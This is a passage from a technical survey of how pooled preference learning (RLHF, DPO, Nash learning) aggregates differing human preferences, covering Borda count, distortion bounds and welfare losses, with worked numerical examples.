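The next table shows such a population, with three responses to one prompt. It simplifies the last of the proofs by Shirali and colleagues.

| Share of population | Utility of response 1 | Utility of response 2 | Utility of response 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sixth | 3.37 | 0 | 0 |
| One sixth | −0.55 | 0 | 0 |
| One third | 0 | 0.69 | 0 |
| One third | 0 | 0 | 0.69 |
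| Average | 0.47 | 0.23 | 0.23 |

People in the first row choose response 1 over either alternative 97% of the time and those in the second row do so 37% of the time, which averages to two thirds. Those in the third row choose response 2 over either alternative two thirds of the time, and those in the fourth row do the same with response 3. In a comparison of any two responses, one third of the population therefore favours the first by two to one, another third favours the second by the same margin, and the remaining third chooses at random, so every choice frequency is exactly 50%.

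A single Bradley–Terry chooser who is indifferent between all three responses would produce exactly these frequencies. Yet response 1 has twice the average utility of the others. If we swap the roles of response 1 and either other response, that other response has the highest average utility and the frequencies stay at 50%. So even comparing every pair doesn't, in general, let us identify average utility. The same construction works with any number of responses.

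More queries can help if the analyst also limits how people may differ. The construction needs an extra type for every extra response, so it doesn't rule out positive results for a small, fixed number of types. Procaccia and colleagues say that their theorem is consistent with a 2022 result by Zhang and colleagues, which requires enough alternatives. Aouad and colleagues instead assume that people's utilities are distributed symmetrically around the averages, which lets them recover the order of the averages.

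Comparisons between lotteries can also reveal more than comparisons between fixed responses. If everyone ranks lotteries by expected utility, choice frequencies determine the distribution of preferences in the population. *On the (Non-)Uniqueness of Random Non-Expected Utility* (2026) finds that the same holds for a model of disappointment aversion, in which people give extra weight to disappointing outcomes. In the weighted model, another alternative to expected utility, it holds with three prizes but fails with four. Whether choice frequencies determine this distribution therefore depends on the theory of choice that the analyst assumes. Even when they do, the analyst still needs a common unit for different people's utilities to calculate average utility.

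### What the frequencies fix and what they leave open

Unlimited anonymous labels determine the following:

- **The margin of choices on each query.** A choice frequency of 60% means that the first response leads by 20 percentage points among labels.
- **Every ranking rule that uses only those margins.** These include majority comparisons and Borda count. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, for noiseless choosers, a rule needs only the margins if and only if its result never changes when two people swap some of their answers while keeping consistent rankings. Among rules that award points for each position in a person's ranking, only Borda count and its rescalings qualify. Counting first places does not. If one person ranks three responses a, b, c and another ranks them c, b, a, every pair is tied, and a and c have one first place each. If the rankings are b, a, c and c, a, b, every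 pair is still tied, but b has taken a's first place.
- **Whether a single Bradley–Terry chooser could have produced the data.** As the three-response example shows, this is different from whether everyone is alike.

The same labels leave these facts open:

- **The average utility difference.** Without further assumptions, neither its size nor its sign is identifiable.
- **How many people prefer each response.** Under the Bradley–Terry model, a 60% frequency can come from a population in which everybody mildly prefers the first response. It can also come from one in which 21% strongly prefer the first response and 79% very slightly prefer the second. The majority of choices and the majority of people can therefore be on opposite sides.
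- **How much people differ.** Halpern and colleagues observe that one comparison per person cannot distinguish universal indifference from an even split between strong opposing preferences, and Shirali and colleagues prove that a broad class of estimators cannot recover the variance of utility differences from anonymous labels.
- **Which choices go together.** If 60% choose the first response on each of two queries, the same people may be in the majority both times, or as few as 20% may have chosen the first response on both.

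## What pooled training learns instead

Pooled training fits one reward model to everyone's labels. With unlimited labels, the model converges to a definite limit, though not to average utility. We can describe this limit as a ranking by Borda count, as a weighted mean of people's preferences, or as a model with the same effects on people as copying a randomly drawn labeller. All three descriptions follow from one condition on the best-fitting model.

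### The condition on the best fit

Suppose we describe each response by a list of numbers called features, such as its length or how often it hedges. The reward model multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. Let θ be the list of weights and x the list of differences between the two responses' features for a given query. The reward gap is then θ · x, the weighted sum of these differences.

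Recall that the training penalty on a query has slope σ(gap) − p, where p is the choice frequency. Changing one feature's weight moves the gap in proportion to the difference in that feature. At the best fit, therefore,

average over queries of (σ(θ · x) − p) · x = 0.

If no single Bradley–Terry chooser could have produced the labels, the model's predictions are wrong on some queries. The condition requires only that the errors, weighted by each feature, sum to zero. So a model that overestimates the appeal of longer responses on some queries must underestimate it on others.

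### Ranking by Borda count

The most flexible reward model gives every response its own reward. In the notation above, each response has a feature that equals 1 for that response and 0 for all others. The condition then applies to each response separately, so the number of wins the model predicts for a response, across all the comparisons that include it, must equal the number the response actually gets.

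Suppose the developer draws both responses in each comparison independently from the same distribution, D. Then for every response y,

average over y′ of σ(r(y) − r(y′)) = average over y′ of the share of people who choose y over y′,

where r is the reward and y′ is an opponent drawn from D. The right-hand side is the Borda count of y. The left-hand side depends on y only through its reward, and it increases with that reward. A response with a higher Borda count must therefore have a higher reward.

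Siththaranjan and colleagues proved this for opponents drawn uniformly, with a small penalty on large rewards to make the solution unique. Shirali and colleagues extended it to DPO and to any D (Proposition 4.2). With DPO, the Borda order applies to the ratio between a response's probability after training and its probability in the starting model. A response with a high Borda count can therefore stay rare if the starting model seldom produced it.

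If everyone has the same utilities, the Borda order matches the utility order, because a response with higher utility is more likely to beat any given opponent. The two orders can differ when people's utilities differ. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that when people choose without noise, a response's Borda count is its average percentile in their rankings. Someone who strongly prefers a response to their second choice and someone who barely prefers it both rank it first, so they add the same amount to its Borda count.

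They illustrate the effect with a simulation in which the responses are numbers between 0 and 1. Everybody values a response below 0.8 at its own number. From 0.8 upwards, half the population values a response at twice its number and the other half values it at zero. Every response's average utility equals its number, so the best response is 1. But half the population ranks that response at the bottom, and its Borda count is only 0.55, the same as for the response 0.45. Ordinary preference learning produced utilities that closely matched the Borda counts, not the averages.

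Borda count can also favor one response when a majority and average utility both favor another. Suppose 51% of people value three responses at 10, 1 and 0, the other 49% value them at 0, 2 and 1, and nobody makes mistakes. The first response has the highest average, 5.1 against 1.5 and 0.5, and a majority chooses it over either alternative. If we sample the responses equally often, its Borda count is 0.51. The second response has a higher Borda count, 0.66, mostly because everybody chooses it over the third.

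Siththaranjan and colleagues also tested pooling on real labels, though they pooled two labelling criteria rather than two groups of people. They used a public dataset from the AI company Anthropic, in which labellers judged half the comparisons by helpfulness and half by harmlessness. They then tested reward models on pairs of responses, one safe and one harmful, where the harmful response had been produced by a "jailbreak", a prompt designed to get around a model's safeguards. The model trained on the harmlessness labels scored the harmful response higher on 4% of prompts, compared with 52% for the model trained on the helpfulness labels and 25% for the model trained on both. This shows that pooling can weaken a preference that is clear in one half of the data. It isn't specific evidence of Borda count, because many ways of averaging would produce a figure in between.

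### When the response nobody strongly favours wins

Shirali and colleagues give an example about the length of summaries. Three equally common types of people have these utilities:

| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type A | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Type B | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Type C | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average utility | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |
| Borda count, equal sampling | 0.499 | 0.502 | 0.499 |

Type A strongly favours long summaries and type B strongly favours short ones. Only type C likes medium-length summaries best, and only slightly. Medium-length summaries have the lowest average utility but the highest Borda count. For example, types A and C each choose a medium-length summary over a short one 73% of the time, and type B does so 5% of the time, for an average of 50.3%.

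That lead is very small. If types A and B valued their favourites at 5 instead of 4, medium would get 49.3% of the choices and finish last. But if everyone's noise level were halved, it would get 59%, with the same average utilities. The example shows that two mild preferences can outweigh one strong preference when σ has flattened the strong one, but not that pooled training always favours a compromise.

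The same thing happened with DPO on simulated labels for 40 prompts and 40 possible responses. Each of three types had a different ideal response to each prompt. The policy that maximises average utility favoured responses near the ideals of the two outer types, but DPO favoured responses near the ideal of the middle type.

### A weighted mean of preferences

Borda count describes how pooled training orders responses, but not how much each person influences the order. Aouad and colleagues determine this influence for people whose utilities are linear in the features. Each person has a list of weights β, just as the reward model has θ, and the target is the average of β over the population.

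For a single person, p = σ(β · x), so the condition on the best fit becomes

average of σ(θ · x) · x = average over people and queries of σ(β · x) · x.

Suppose the feature differences follow a Gaussian distribution centred on zero. A result called Stein's lemma then lets us replace the average of σ(β · x) · x with β times the average slope of σ, multiplied by the features' covariance matrix. That matrix appears on both sides and cancels. This leaves

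θ is proportional to the average over people of w(β) · β,

where w(β) is the average slope of σ over the queries a person might answer. The slope of σ equals σ(1 − σ), which is the variance of a choice made with that probability. It is 0.25 for someone who is indifferent and about 0.05 for someone with a utility difference of 3. Pooled training therefore gives each person a weight equal to their average choice variance, and the most decisive people get the lowest weights.

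The next table gives these weights when the features are independent and have a standard deviation of 1. The strength of a preference is the length of the vector β, which is also the typical size of the person's utility differences.

| Strength of preference | Weight | Weight × strength |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.207 | 0.207 |
| 4 | 0.091 | 0.365 |
| 10 | 0.039 | 0.393 |
| Without limit | approaches 0 | approaches 0.399 |

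Suppose half the population cares only about accuracy, with strength 1, and the other half cares only about brevity, with strength 4. The population's average weight on brevity is then four times its average weight on accuracy, but in the pooled model the ratio is only 1.8 (0.365/0.207).

The pooled weight can also have the wrong sign. Suppose 70% of people value a feature at +1 and 30% value it at −4. The average is −0.5, so a model that maximises average utility should avoid the feature. But the pooled weight is proportional to 0.7 × 0.207 − 0.3 × 0.365, or about +0.04, so the reward model favours it.

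As a person's preference grows stronger, their influence on pooled training approaches a ceiling, as the last column of the table shows. The weight shrinks towards zero, but the preference it multiplies grows at the same rate. Aouad and colleagues' conclusion that, in the limit, pooled training ignores the people who care most is therefore too strong. In the example about brevity, even an unlimited preference for it could raise the ratio only from 1.8 to 1.9. People with very strong preferences still have more influence than people with weak ones, but much less than their utilities would justify.

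The exact formula depends on the Gaussian assumption, which a language model's internal features may not satisfy, but σ flattens even without that assumption.

### Copying a random labeller

Wojtowicz and colleagues compare pooled training to a simple rule for choosing between two responses. The rule randomly picks one of the people who label that query and gives the response that person would choose. They state in Proposition 4 that a model trained on pooled labels gives each person the same total welfare as this rule would.

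Recall that a person's gain on a query is their utility difference times (q − 1/2), where q is the model's probability of giving the first response. If the utility difference is β · x, the person's average gain over all queries is

β · (average of (q − 1/2) · x).

The trained model has q = σ(θ · x), and the random-labeller rule has q = p. The condition on the best fit makes the average of q · x the same for both, so each person's average gain is the same under either one.

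On the query where types A and B are equally common and have utility differences of +3 and −1, both the model and the rule give the first response 61% of the time. Type A gains 0.33 and type B loses 0.11, for an average gain of 0.11. Always giving the first response would produce an average gain of 0.5.

This result needs several conditions:

- **Training and deployment must have the same mix of queries.** The model's errors cancel only in the proportions on which the developer trained it. If a model overestimates the appeal of technical detail on medical questions and underestimates it on programming questions, those errors may cancel in training but not for users who ask only medical questions.
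- **People's utilities must be linear in the model's own features.** The condition on the best fit has no bearing on aspects of a response that people care about but the features omit.
- **The model must choose between responses with probability σ(reward gap).** RLHF produces that behaviour if the starting model gives both responses equal probability and the price of drift, β in the RLHF objective, is 1. A developer who sets a lower price gets a model that picks the higher-reward response more often than a random labeller would.

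The result also concerns totals, so on any one query the trained model may choose quite differently from a random labeller, as long as the differences cancel out over the whole mix.

What pooled training learns also depends on who happens to label each query. If few low-income students label questions about paying for college, a random labeller on those questions will seldom be one of them. Developers could deliberately choose each group's share of the labels, but when they simply pool labels, the shares depend on who did the labelling.

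### How the descriptions fit together

We can check the three descriptions against each other on the +3/−1 query, where the pooled reward gap is 0.45. The gap is positive, as it must be, because the first response has the higher Borda count (0.56 against 0.44 if we sample both responses equally often). The gap is also a weighted mean of +3 and −1 that gives the more decisive type A only 36% of the weight, although A makes up half the population. Finally, σ(0.45) is 61%, which is the chance that a random labeller chooses the first response.

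With more responses, the three results apply to different reward models. The Borda result requires a model that can set each response's reward separately. A model with only a few features may not be able to produce the Borda order, and the other two results describe the compromise it learns instead. Large neural networks fall between these cases because they are flexible but still have to give similar rewards to responses they represent similarly.

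### The ranking depends on which responses were sampled

Borda count averages over opponents, so it depends on how often each opponent appears. Average utility does not. Shirali and colleagues show how much this can matter with two equally common types and three responses:

| | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type A | 6 | 1 | 4 |
| Type B | 3 | 9 | 4 |
| Average utility | 4.5 | 5 | 4 |

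Response 2 has the highest average and narrowly beats response 1 in a direct comparison, with 50.2% of the choices. The result is so close because type A almost always chooses response 1 and type B almost always chooses response 2.

Response 1 does better against response 3 than response 2 does. Type B values response 1 only one unit less than response 3, and so still chooses it 27% of the time. Type A values response 2 three units less than response 3 and chooses it only 5% of the time. Overall, response 1 wins 57.5% of its comparisons with response 3, and response 2 wins 52.0%. The more often response 3 appears, the better response 1 does relative to response 2.

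| Share of sampled responses that are response 3 | Borda count of response 1 | Borda count of response 2 | Ranked higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.5005 | 0.5014 | Response 2 |
| 4% | 0.5020 | 0.5018 | Response 1 |
| 33% | 0.524 | 0.507 | Response 1 |

The order changes when response 3 makes up about 3.7% of the sample, if the other two are equally common. Preferences are the same in every row, and every row assumes unlimited labels, so collecting more data of the same kind wouldn't remove the dependence on sampling.

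Even a response that neither type wants can change which response wins. If response 3 were worth 2 to everybody, neither type would rank it first, and it would have the lowest average. Without it, response 2 has a higher Borda count than response 1. If we add it and sample all three equally, response 1 leads by 0.62 to 0.55.

The ranking also depends on the noise level. In the original example with equal sampling, doubling everyone's noise level while keeping their utilities the same puts response 2 ahead again, by 0.523 to 0.513.

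The result of pooled training depends on the sampling distribution only if there are at least three responses and no single Bradley–Terry chooser could produce all of the population's choice frequencies. If one could, pooled training finds that chooser's utilities, up to a constant, under any sampling distribution.

### A test on opinion surveys

To find out how often real disagreements have this structure, Shirali and colleagues analysed 1,519 questions with at least three answer options from 19 Pew Research Center surveys. They grouped respondents by political leaning and treated each group as a type. They inferred each group's utilities from how often its members picked each option, assuming that the probability of picking an option is proportional to exp(utility).

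They calculated the Borda counts from these utilities under equal sampling. For every pair of options, they looked for the smallest change in the sampling distribution that would reverse the pair's order while keeping every option in the sample. They measured the change by total variation distance, the amount of probability that has to move from some options to others.

Some change in sampling could alter the ranking on 306 questions (20%) and the top option on 136. For half of the 306 questions, a distance of less than 0.23 was enough. A developer who sampled four options equally could move the sample that distance by shifting 23 percentage points of it from some options to others.

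One question asked 5,101 people how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase, with options from A, "very likely", to D, "not at all likely". Option C had the highest Borda count under equal sampling, although it was the second or third choice of each political group. D had the highest average utility and was the first choice of Republicans and the second choice of people with no party leaning. Moving 20% of the sampling probability was enough to take C out of first place.

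The test is limited as evidence about chatbots. People who answered the vehicle question were describing themselves, not choosing a response for others to receive. The method also ignores disagreement within each political group, which could make the rankings more or less sensitive than they appear. On most of the questions, Borda count and average utility gave the same ranking, which the researchers suggest may be because the groups' answers were often similar. Still, the 306 questions show that the three-response example doesn't depend on implausible utilities.

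### Is Borda count good enough?

A developer could accept all this and still argue that Borda count is a reasonable goal in itself. Societies have used voting rules for centuries without measuring anyone's utility. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* says that Jean-Charles de Borda introduced or reintroduced this one in the eighteenth century. It uses every comparison and tends to favour responses that many people find acceptable. In the 51/49 example, the response with the highest Borda count was everybody's first or second choice, whereas the one with the highest average utility was the last choice of 49%.

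Limiting the influence of strong preferences can also be an advantage, because a fanatic's utilities can look the same as those of a student in need. Siththaranjan and colleagues think this limit was a mistake in the Pell Grant case, but they warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences "could be quite dangerous".

Some objections to Borda count come from an old debate about voting rules. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) points out that Borda count can reject a Condorcet winner, an option that beats every other in direct comparisons, as it did in the 51/49 example. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* cites a 2025 result by Xiao and colleagues that RLHF respects majorities if only one person labels each comparison. But the majority on each pair is then one person's choice, which is weak evidence of what most people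 would choose.

People can also manipulate Borda count by pretending to dislike a strong rival to their favourite. Wojtowicz and colleagues find that the incentive to misreport disappears as labellers become perfectly decisive, because the model then behaves like a vote on each query. That result assumes the model samples its responses as the random-labeller rule does. If the model always gave the response with the highest Borda count, the incentive would return.

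The dependence on sampling is a more serious problem for this defence, because the old arguments for Borda count assume a fixed list of candidates. An election ballot lists each candidate once, and everyone knows the list in advance. In preference learning, the candidates are the responses the model happened to generate, and each one counts in proportion to how often it appeared. If a model produces many near-copies of one response, every other response's Borda count depends more heavily on how it does against that one. When developers update the model and collect new labels on its outputs, the candidates change, so the ranking can change even if nobody's preferences do.

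Common ways of building datasets move the learned rewards further from any standard voting rule. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) analyses datasets that pair the best of N sampled responses with the worst, or with a random one of the rest. The quality of a response then affects which responses it is compared with. The proof that rewards follow Borda count doesn't apply, because it requires every response to be compared with the same mix of alternatives.

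A developer could answer this objection by choosing a reference distribution, publishing it and defending it, just as an electoral authority decides who may appear on the ballot. Using Borda count would then be a deliberate choice, and people could debate its merits and how much average utility it might lose. In ordinary pooled training, the distribution results from the starting model, the sampling settings and the method of assembling pairs, which developers usually choose for other reasons.

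## How much welfare can be lost

Borda count differs from average utility, but it might still pick responses that are nearly as good. Gölz and colleagues measure how bad a method's choice could be, across all the populations that fit its data, with a ratio they call distortion, a term from research on voting rules.

### Distortion

Suppose every person's utility for every response lies between 0 and 1, and a person chooses response x over response y with probability

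σ(β · (utility of x − utility of y)).

Here β measures how reliably people choose what they prefer. It is not the coefficient on the drift penalty in the RLHF objective. At β = 0, people choose at random. At β = 5, someone who values one response at 1 and another at 0 chooses the better one 99.3% of the time. In the units of the earlier sections, β is the largest utility difference anyone can have.

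A method's distortion on a population is the highest average utility any response achieves, divided by the average utility the method delivers with unlimited labels. The method's overall distortion is the largest value of this ratio across all populations. A distortion of 1 means the method always finds the best response, and a distortion of 2 means it may deliver only half the highest possible average utility.

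This ratio, unlike a comparison of averages, depends on where zero is. If two responses have average utilities of 0.2 and 0.1, picking the worse one gives a ratio of 2. If we add 0.5 to everyone's utilities, people make the same choices and still lose 0.1, but the ratio falls to 1.17. We can't tell from the labels which case applies. Taking the worst case over all populations means we don't need to know, but the largest ratios then tend to come from populations in which most people get very little utility from any response. Giving everyone the same β also makes the familiar assumption that people share a noise level.

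### A limit for every method

If each person labels only one pair and there are many responses, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) · (1 + exp(−β))/(1 − exp(−β)).

This is about 1.08 at β = 1 and 2.53 at β = 5, and it approaches β/2 as β grows. It follows from the impossibility theorem, so more labels don't lower it.

In their proof, Gölz and colleagues hide one valuable response, a, among m responses. A small minority values a at 1 and every other response at 0. Everyone else values a at 0 and every other response at a small number ε. We can choose the minority's share so that a wins exactly half of its comparisons. The other responses tie with one another because everybody is indifferent between them. Every choice frequency is then 50%, so it is impossible to tell from the labels which response is a. Any method must give at least one response a probability of 1/m or less,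 and for some population that response is a.

With β = 5 and ε = 0.01, the minority makes up 2.5% of the population. The average utility of a is 0.0247, which is 2.53 times the average of 0.0098 for each other response. A method that picks at random has a distortion of 1.43 with two responses, 2.20 with ten and 2.50 with a hundred.

The formula measures how much σ flattens. A weak preference of size ε shifts a person's choice probability by about βε/4. If σ were a straight line, a preference of size 1 would shift the probability by β/4, but the actual shift is only σ(β) − 1/2. The bound is β/4 divided by σ(β) − 1/2, which is the factor by which choices understate the strongest preferences relative to the weakest.

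In the example, the loss is only 0.015 on a scale from 0 to 1, because almost everyone is nearly indifferent. But a high ratio can come with a large loss. If ε is 0.35 and the minority is 42% of the population, every choice frequency is still 50%. Average welfare is then 0.42 for response a and 0.20 for the others, so a method that picks another response loses about a fifth of the scale.

If each person labels more than one pair, a method could in principle use the correlations between their answers to find *a*. The bound still applies to any method that gives a probability of at most 1/m to a response that loses to every other response by majority. Borda count and maximal lotteries both meet that condition.

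### Nash learning from human feedback

Nash learning from human feedback, which Rémi Munos and colleagues proposed as an alternative to reward models, achieves the lowest distortion that the bound allows. It treats training as a game in which two players each choose a policy. A player's score is the probability that a random person prefers its response, minus the probability that the person prefers the other player's. The goal of training is an equilibrium, a policy that no other policy beats on average. If three responses beat one another in a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium policy is a random mixture of them.

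The guarantee follows because the equilibrium policy gets at least half the votes against every alternative, including the policy with the highest average utility. A policy that at least ties with the best one in votes can't be too far behind it in utility. For any two utilities u and v between 0 and 1,

σ(β(u − v)) − 1/2 ≤ β · (u/4 − ℓv), where ℓ = (σ(β) − 1/2)/β.

If u is larger than v, this holds because σ lies below its tangent at zero, which has slope 1/4. If u is smaller, it holds because σ lies below the straight line that joins its values at −β and 0, which has slope ℓ. Now let u be a person's utility under the equilibrium policy and v their utility under the best policy. When we average over people and over the responses that each policy produces, the left side is at least zero, so

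average utility of the equilibrium policy ≥ 4ℓ · (average utility of the best policy).

The distortion is therefore at most 1/(4ℓ), which equals the lower bound. The same argument applies to a single response that wins or ties every majority contest.

Gölz and colleagues suggest a realistic value for β by supposing that people choose their least favourite response over their favourite 1% of the time. That gives a β of about 4.6 and a distortion of 2.34, which they consider quite reasonable for a worst case. A developer could still lose 57% of the achievable welfare, but no method can guarantee a smaller loss from one anonymous label per person.

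### RLHF and DPO

Without a penalty for drift, RLHF and DPO always give the response with the highest Borda count. Gölz and colleagues prove that Borda count always has higher distortion than Nash learning, but never more than the square of Nash learning's distortion. The bound is a square because the proof uses the inequality above twice, once to compare the Borda winner with an average opponent and once to compare that opponent with the best response.

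| β | Chance of choosing a response worth 1 over one worth 0 | Distortion of Nash learning, the lowest possible | Distortion of RLHF and DPO without a penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.12 to 1.17 |
| 3 | 95% | 1.66 | 1.99 to 2.75 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 3.48 to 6.42 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 8.03 to 25.0 |

The last column gives a range because the exact worst case is unknown. The lower end comes from an example with three responses, one of which is sampled far more often than the others. As β grows, the lower end approaches β, which is twice the distortion of Nash learning.

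Training on majority votes instead ranks responses by how many majority contests they win, which Halpern and colleagues identify as Copeland's rule. If there are no ties, the Copeland winner beats every other response directly or through one intermediate response, so its distortion can't exceed the square either.

### When the model must stay near its starting point

When drift is limited, Gölz and colleagues compare each method with the best policy within the limit. Nash learning keeps its guarantee for any starting model, any limit on drift and any way of sampling the comparisons. The guarantee also holds if a penalty replaces the hard limit. But the worst-case distortion of RLHF and DPO now grows exponentially with β.

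Their construction uses a response that is common in the comparisons but almost absent from the starting model. These are its utilities at β = 10:

| | Share of population | Response a | Response b | Response c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 99.95% | 0.1 | 0 | 1 |
| Minority | 0.05% | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average utility | | 0.09995 | 0.00045 | 0.99955 |

The starting model almost never produces c, and the limit on drift prevents training from changing that. The policy can only choose between a and b, and a is 220 times as good. Suppose that c appears in the comparisons many thousands of times as often as a or b. The rewards of a and b then depend almost entirely on how they do against c. The majority nearly always chooses c over either of them, so its preference for a over b hardly affects these rewards. The minority nearly always chooses b over c. As a result, b beats c in 0.050% of comparisons,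 while a beats it in 0.035%. RLHF therefore gives b the higher reward and trains the model to produce it.

This example depends on a large mismatch between the responses being compared and those the starting model produces. If the comparisons come from the starting model itself, as in the usual three-stage process, nobody knows whether the distortion can still grow exponentially. A developer who reuses comparisons between another model's responses has more reason to worry about exponential distortion.

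If developers don't draw the two responses in a pair independently, the distortion of RLHF has no upper limit at any β above 0. Gölz and colleagues apply this result to Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard on which users compare answers from two anonymous models. Chatbot Arena ranks models by fitting a single Bradley–Terry model to everyone's votes, and it shows new and highly ranked models more often. The top model could therefore be much less useful on average than one ranked below it.

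### When people agree

All these constructions combine strong preferences on one side with weak ones on the other. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, prove that the loss is smaller when people want similar things. Let R be how much average utility would rise if everyone could have their own favourite response instead of sharing the best single policy. A policy that no other policy beats on average then loses at most

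(D − 1) · R,

where D is the lowest possible distortion for the given β. At β = 5, the loss is at most 1.53 times R. If everybody has the same favourite and the limit on drift allows the model to give it, R is zero and nothing is lost.

This helps a developer who can respond differently to different groups. Brodkey and colleagues train one policy that accounts for a user's groups, which may overlap, and guarantee each group the same distortion bound relative to the best policy for that group. If group membership reveals nothing about preferences, the worst case is no better than before.

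They tested the method on people's ratings of four coffees, training on one simulated comparison per person and measuring welfare with separate ratings. The highest distortion in any group averaged 1.28 under Nash learning and 1.08 under their method. Both losses are modest, but four coffees are unlikely to divide people as sharply as the constructions above.

### Losses in four domains

Wojtowicz and colleagues used people's choices about kidney patients, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot responses to estimate welfare losses. They fitted a linear utility function to each person's choices and assumed that a deployed model would face the same queries. They then compared the model that maximises average utility with a rule that picks one person at random and decides every query as that person would if they never made mistakes.

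Pooled training approaches the random-person rule as labellers become perfectly decisive, if everyone labels each query equally often. With noisier labels, pooled training may lose more or less welfare than the rule does. Noise helps on the +3/−1 query, where pooled training achieves an average gain of 0.11 and the rule achieves none. If everybody slightly preferred the same response, noise would hurt, because the rule would always choose that response while pooled training would sometimes choose another.

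| Domain | Welfare lost | Average majority margin | Accuracy of the fitted utilities on new choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney allocation | 15.7% | 0.66 | 87.8% |
| Chatbot responses | 26.0% | 0.60 | 74.5% |
| Food donation | 31.0% | 0.52 | 79.5% |
| Trolley problems | 41.8% | 0.41 | 60.1% |

The second column measures gains over choosing at random. A loss of 26% means that the rule achieves 74% of the gain that the best model would. The bounds above are for distortion ratios, which measure utility from zero, so they don't apply to these percentages. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that the random-person rule can achieve an arbitrarily small fraction of the best gain when a few people care intensely about something and most others have a weak preference the other way.

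That pattern is largely absent from the four datasets. In the kidney and food data, people mostly agree about which features count in a recipient's favour but differ in how much weight they give them. In the trolley and chatbot data, people often also disagree about whether a feature counts for or against an option.

This difference doesn't fully explain the losses, because the food data show a larger loss than the chatbot data. People who agree on every feature can still disagree about a particular case. For example, everybody may prefer sending food to poorer places and to nearer ones, but they may still disagree when the poorer place is farther away.

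The majority margin tracks the losses better. It is the gap between the shares of people who favour each option, averaged over queries. A split of 83% to 17% on one query gives a margin of 0.66. If everyone cared equally about that query, the random-person rule would achieve 66% of the best possible gain and lose 34%. The measured losses are all smaller than this calculation suggests, as we would expect if people agree more on the queries where more is at stake.

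### What fitted utilities can show

The trolley figure is the least reliable of the four. The data come from the Moral Machine experiment, in which people choose between two groups of characters, and the model fits 20 features for each person. Its average cross-entropy on new choices was 1.005, worse than the 0.693 it would get by predicting 50% every time. The fitted utilities therefore give predictions that are much too confident, and their errors probably exaggerate the welfare loss. Random errors in individual fits make people appear to disagree more than they do, but these errors largely cancel in the average that defines the best model.

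The fitted strength of a preference also depends partly on the method. If a linear utility function can reproduce all of someone's choices, the fit keeps improving as the utilities grow. The researchers penalize large weights to stop this growth, so the penalty partly determines how strongly very consistent people appear to care. This is a particular concern in the food data, which have 19 participants with 45 choices each. The fits also assume that everyone's choices are equally noisy.

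Wojtowicz and colleagues checked whether linear utilities were too simple by adding a squared term for each feature. This allows, for example, the value of an extra year of life to fall as the years add up. The change clearly improved predictions only for kidney allocation, where it helped for 56 of 77 people. When people were asked the same questions again, the linear model predicted 89.9% of their answers correctly and the quadratic model 92.5%. No model could have exceeded 93.1%, because people sometimes contradicted their earlier answers. If the quadratic utilities are correct, a developer who uses the linear ones loses 1.1% of the achievable welfare on kidney allocation and at most 4.0% in any domain. But both models infer how strong preferences are from choices in the same way, so comparing them doesn't test whether that inference is right.

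It is also unclear whose welfare these utilities measure. The people who chose between kidney patients or answered trolley problems were not among those their choices would affect. A loss in these domains means that decisions depart from respondents' moral views, which may differ from what is good for the patients. The chatbot annotators were judging something they might use themselves, but their fitted utilities depend on only 15 features of each response, and the researchers don't claim that 15 are enough.

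## Reweighting labels, with and without identities

Pooled training gives decisive people less influence than their utilities justify, so a natural fix is to give their labels more weight. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that pooled training can recover the population's average preference exactly if a developer can choose a separate weight for each person on each query. But calculating those weights requires knowing the preferences that training was supposed to reveal.

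### Which parameters the weights can recover

As before, a person's utility difference on a query is β · x and the model's reward gap is θ · x, where x is the vector of feature differences. We call β and θ parameters to distinguish them from the label weights, which are each person's share of the influence on a query and add up to 1.

If person n has label weight πₙ on a query, training treats the weighted average of people's choice probabilities as the choice frequency. A parameter θ therefore fits the query exactly if

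σ(θ · x) = sum over people of πₙ · σ(βₙ · x).

Wojtowicz and colleagues call θ individually mix-recoverable if, for every query, some set of label weights makes this equation true. The weights may change from query to query. They call θ anonymously mix-recoverable if the equation holds on every query when everyone has the same weight.

Their Proposition 7 gives a simple test. A parameter is individually mix-recoverable if and only if, on every query, θ · x lies between the lowest and the highest utility difference in the population. One direction follows because a weighted average of choice probabilities can't fall outside the range of those probabilities, and σ is increasing. For the other direction, take the two people with the lowest and highest utility differences on a query, ignore everyone else, and give the second person the weight

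(σ(θ · x) − σ(lowest)) / (σ(highest) − σ(lowest)).

This lies between 0 and 1 and makes the equation true. If everyone has the same utility difference, any weights will do.

Any weighted average of people's preferences passes the test, since an average lies between the extremes. That includes the equal-weight average that a utilitarian developer wants. With the right label weights, the model's error is zero on every query, so the condition for the best fit holds however often each query is sampled.

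Parameters that aren't averages of anyone's preferences can also pass the test. Suppose one person values accuracy at 1 and brevity at 0, another does the reverse, and each query varies only one of the two features. A developer who uses only the first person's labels on accuracy and only the second's on brevity gets a model that assigns both features a value of 1, although the average is 0.5 for each. Swapping the two people produces a model that assigns both a value of 0. A query in which one response is better on both features would rule out these two models, because the utility difference is 1 for both people but 2 and 0 for the models. But if there are few such queries, whoever sets the weights still has a lot of freedom.

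### The +3/−1 query and a larger version of it

Suppose two responses differ only in how much detail they give. Type A values a unit of detail at +3 and type B at −1, so the average is +1. In a second query, the responses differ by two units, so everyone's utility difference doubles.

| | One unit of detail | Two units of detail |
|---|---|---|
| Utility differences of types A and B | +3 and −1 | +6 and −2 |
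| Probabilities of choosing the first response | 95.3% and 26.9% | 99.8% and 11.9% |
| Frequency that would imply the true average | 73.1% | 88.1% |
| Label weight on type A that produces it | 0.68 | 0.87 |
| Frequency with equal weights | 61.1% | 55.8% |
| Value of a unit of detail implied by equal weights | 0.45 | 0.12 |

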